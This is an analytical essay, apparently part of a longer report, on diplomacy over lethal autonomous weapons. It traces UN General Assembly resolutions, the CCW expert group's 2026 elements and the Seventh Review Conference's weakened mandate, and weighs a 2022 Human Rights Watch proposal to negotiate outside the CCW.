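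Egypt's delegate called progress in Geneva "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. But Egypt wanted any rules to come from the UN, and it objected to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties partly because governments had concluded them elsewhere. Pakistan opposed arms treaties made outside the UN on principle. Docherty treated her two routes, a standalone process and one run by the General Assembly, as more or less interchangeable, but these objections apply only to the standalone process.

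A second group of states did not want a treaty yet, or had not committed to one, and voted yes because the resolution kept the CCW as the main forum. The United States stated that it did "not support the creation of a parallel process", and Australia took the same position. Japan called the GGE the most appropriate forum for making rules. South Korea wanted it to remain the central one and warned against an "arbitrary deadline". China, which abstained, thought that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process. A resolution that moved negotiations to New York would have been stronger, but it would probably have lost some of this group's votes.

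Russia never believed in this deference. In 2023 it described the first resolution as an attempt to undermine the GGE and move the subject to the UN, and in 2024 it said that the sponsors' main aim was a parallel track. The campaigners did want another forum. In April 2025 Stop Killer Robots considered a CCW mandate unlikely and called for a forum without a veto. But the governments' resolutions of 2025 and 2026 favoured the CCW, and by then the campaign was also working through it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to use the First Committee to declare their support for negotiations and then, in November, to back a mandate for a CCW protocol.

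The timing explains much of this, because the GGE's mandate was due to end in 2026 and the Review Conference would decide what came next. Supporters had a draft text and a date, and a large vote in New York might make it more embarrassing to object in Geneva. Belgium warned the committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders’ confidence" in the CCW. The vote did not have the effect supporters wanted. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others led to an agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding.

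### Did the 2022 report influence these steps?

The joint statement of October 2022 came before Docherty's report, so the report cannot have prompted it. The conferences and resolutions came after the report, but that does not show that the report caused them. When Russia, the United States, China, Brazil, Pakistan and Egypt explained their votes in 2023, none of them mentioned the report. The 2025 resolution thanks civil society organizations in general terms and names none of their publications.

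Diplomats seldom credit an advocacy report in such speeches, so their silence proves little. Human Rights Watch could also have influenced governments in private or through the coalition it co-founded. The coalition's 2025 briefing repeats Docherty's main arguments, including her objection to the veto and her appeal to earlier disarmament treaties, which is evidence that her reasoning circulated among campaigners. But the governments adopted a different plan. Docherty had asked them to negotiate outside the CCW, and they used the General Assembly to urge the CCW to negotiate.

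## Did the CCW stay deadlocked?

Some treaty supporters feared that a rival process would look like bad faith. They had particular reason to fear this in 2022, because supporters had long asked the CCW to make progress and governments had put three proposals on autonomous weapons before the GGE that March.

Human Rights Watch replied that outside talks could run alongside the GGE, and that the three proposals were not worth waiting for. Docherty argued that the American-led principles and the British manual would legitimize autonomous weapons as long as armies followed the guidelines. She considered the third proposal, a protocol, unrealistic. She predicted that the CCW would produce an inadequate voluntary commitment at best.

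The CCW does not prevent its parties from negotiating elsewhere, so the rules would have allowed both sets of talks. But running them at once might have been harder than "An Agenda for Action" suggests. Opponents could have used the outside talks as a reason to stop work in Geneva, and small foreign ministries would have had to staff both. No government tried running both, so the best evidence on whether waiting was worthwhile is what the CCW did in the meantime.

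### From rival proposals to a common text

The CCW's parties held their annual meeting in November 2022, days after Docherty's report came out. Human Rights Watch (2022) told them that the longer the subject stayed in the CCW, the more time developers would have to perfect the weapons and make them commercially viable. The parties kept the subject with the GGE.

A year later, in November 2023, the parties gave the group a more specific task. According to a draft report of the United Nations (2025), they instructed it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Leaving that open made the word "instrument", which had divided the parties in 2021, acceptable to them. This approach was close to what the American delegation had meant in 2022 by "form should follow function". It also let treaty supporters start work on the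 content of a treaty even though the parties had not agreed to one.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented, so they argued over one document instead of several rival papers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. In den Bosch divided the draft into "boxes" that delegates could discuss separately. The first box, on what counts as an autonomous weapon, was still changing in September 2025.

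The chair's papers also used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would have written "meaningful human control". The chair's phrase lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances, and a government could use that flexibility to justify very little. Before the session of March 2026, Reaching Critical Will reported complaints that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had dropped out of the draft. The loss of predictability would matter most to Human Rights Watch, which considers predictability essential to human control. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

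In den Bosch planned to skip the general debate in March and urged delegations not to suggest new ideas. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and set the dates for the following year.

WILPF, the women's league that runs Reaching Critical Will, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week during the March session, partly because a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128 parties at the time.

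The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session, according to a UN transcript of In den Bosch's remarks to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. The report contained the set of elements, but delegations had accepted cuts to reach consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, writes that American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support. A person familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

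Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the group's report for not reflecting all the progress made, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although the organization had written off the CCW four years earlier. In July 2022, objections on the last evening had stripped the GGE's report of its substance, whereas the 2026 report kept enough for treaty supporters to want to build on it.

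### What states wanted from the Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, would decide what to do with the elements. In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol in 2027. An expert group would meet for 25 days in three sessions and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven states said negotiators should build on the September elements, but did not specify any prohibitions.

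On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. France and Germany had changed their position, since they had not expressly asked for a binding instrument in 2022. The United Kingdom did not join the statement.

The next day Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version. Løvold reports that it provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. That was five more days in total than the seven states had proposed, and the negotiations would finish a year later. Both proposals shared the essential aim of producing a protocol.

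Several of the governments behind these proposals had experience leading a treaty process outside the CCW. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru had all belonged to the core group that led the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. Their decision to pursue a CCW mandate shows that even the most likely leaders of an outside process strongly preferred to try the CCW first.

Russia and the United States wanted something much weaker. Both had said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The United States largely favoured leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the existing law of armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or left the outcome unspecified, "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

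### The European Union's right to speak

The first dispute at the conference was about the European Union, not autonomous weapons. The European Union is not a party to the CCW, but it has attended as an observer since the First Review Conference opened in 1995. In recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

On 12 and 13 November, the week before the conference, the parties to two of the CCW's protocols held their annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, recounts that Russia refused to approve the agendas unless the meetings limited all observers, including nongovernmental organizations, to one slot at the end of the day and required them to speak in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that a speaker had broken that requirement,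 the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected. Both meetings closed without an agenda.

Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda in the same way on Monday 16 November. The parties never formally adopted the agenda or their rules of procedure, and spent the whole week in informal session. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that this left the conference without its mandate to review the convention. Rauf did not blame Russia alone. He said many delegations see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says comparatively little about Gaza.

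The consensus rule gave the complaint far more weight than it would have had in the many international bodies that would have put the question of speaking rights to a vote. In the CCW, Russia could hold up a conference on mines, incendiary weapons and autonomous weapons over a grievance about the EU, much as it had held up the GGE in March 2022 over its experts' travel.

### How the mandate lost the word "negotiate"

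Delegations still discussed a mandate despite the informal session. The fullest account of their talks is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details come from unnamed delegates.

Early in the week a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, objectors had put every operative part of the text in square brackets, with weaker alternatives such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". Norway and its partners had kept bracketed texts out of the Oslo Process to prevent objectors from weakening the text in this way.

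Delegations also disagreed about what a protocol would do. In one heavily qualified sentence, its main role was to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules developed only "where necessary". This was a serious concession because it nearly accepted the opponents' argument that existing law is enough.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Treaty supporters then gave way step by step, from a framework protocol to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

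At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which again summarizes the Guardian. The talks ended just before five, with the parties having agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

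Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but he attributes the decisive objections on the last night to Russia alone. The American role is clearer in the weakening of the September report and in the earlier drafts. American negotiators may not have needed to object again once Russia had.

In 2021 the parties told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument. Now they have told it to elaborate the instrument itself. This is a real advance, because the group could in principle write a complete text that includes prohibitions. But the verb and the consensus rule are the same as in 2021, and nobody has promised that the result will be law. The parties would have to agree again at a later meeting to turn it into a protocol, and any of them could object.

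Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

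The mandate left the outcome unspecified, so by the standard Stop Killer Robots had set beforehand, treaty supporters should have rejected it. They could have, since every party has the same veto as Russia. They probably accepted it because the GGE's old mandate was about to expire and a refusal would have left them with no talks at all. Yet a complete breakdown might have made it easier to move negotiations outside the CCW, because a weak agreement gives governments less reason to walk out than a refusal does. Norway launched the Oslo Process after a CCW conference refused to negotiate on cluster munitions.

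### The four complaints about the CCW

Docherty's complaint that the parties lacked a common purpose still held in November 2026, but the minority had shrunk. Stop Killer Robots counted 70 supporters of a binding instrument in 2022 and 98 at the Review Conference, which is 77 percent of the convention's members if all 98 belong to it. The "vast majority" that Human Rights Watch claimed in 2022 is a fair description now. The September elements show that the two camps could agree on some substance, which is more than Docherty expected. They could not agree on whether it should become law, and the final mandate postpones that question.

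Løvold's complaint about consensus has the strongest support. One government removed the word "negotiate" from a text that a clear majority had backed, and also kept the conference from adopting an agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and became a requirement, which rewards anyone willing to withhold agreement. The GGE still adopted its elements in September, but the need for consensus let two governments decide how much of the text stayed in.

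The record on deadlines is more mixed. Docherty wrote that the parties set none, but the 2023 mandate gave the GGE until 2026 to finish the elements, and it finished them on the last scheduled day. A deadline therefore seems to have helped when the task did not commit anyone to new law. In November the deadline worked against treaty supporters. They needed an agreement before the conference ended, while Russia could let time run out, so the supporters made almost all of the concessions on the last night. The parties now have until 2028, and a government that blocks the text until then faces no consequences.

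The CCW became less inclusive. In July 2022 the chair overruled Russia's attempts to silence civil society. In 2026 Russia demanded standing limits on all observers and made adoption of the agenda conditional on them. The decisive bargaining over the mandate also took place in private.

The CCW has so far adopted neither a treaty nor a voluntary commitment, which is nominally the worst case in Docherty's forecast. But the parties now have an agreed set of elements and a mandate to turn them into a document. The mandate allows a protocol, but a voluntary document, which Docherty named as the best likely result, would also satisfy it.

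### Plans to negotiate elsewhere

Calls to leave the CCW began before the conference opened. On 14 November the Norwegian Red Cross's secretary-general, Grete Herlofson, strongly doubted that Russia and the United States would accept legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Like Docherty, she proposed running both tracks at once, and she was addressing the government that had started the Oslo Process. A month earlier, Norway had asked the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a strong negotiating mandate in the CCW.

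After the conference, the calls became blunter. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, implored frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He may have meant the General Assembly, but he did not name a forum. Løvold also concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to work outside the CCW.

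None of these calls came from a government. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to leave. He expected their decision to depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether they have the political will. If he is right, a new process would not start before the end of 2028, about six years after Docherty proposed one.

The bad-faith objection helps explain why governments might wait that long. In 2022 it rested on three proposals that the GGE had just received. From 2027 the group will have an agreed set of elements and an instruction to produce an instrument, so a government that did not want to appear to undermine the CCW in 2022 will have more reason to hesitate. Docherty's answer is that both tracks can run at once. Supporters could then begin before 2028 without abandoning the CCW, though they would still need a government willing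 to host the first meeting.
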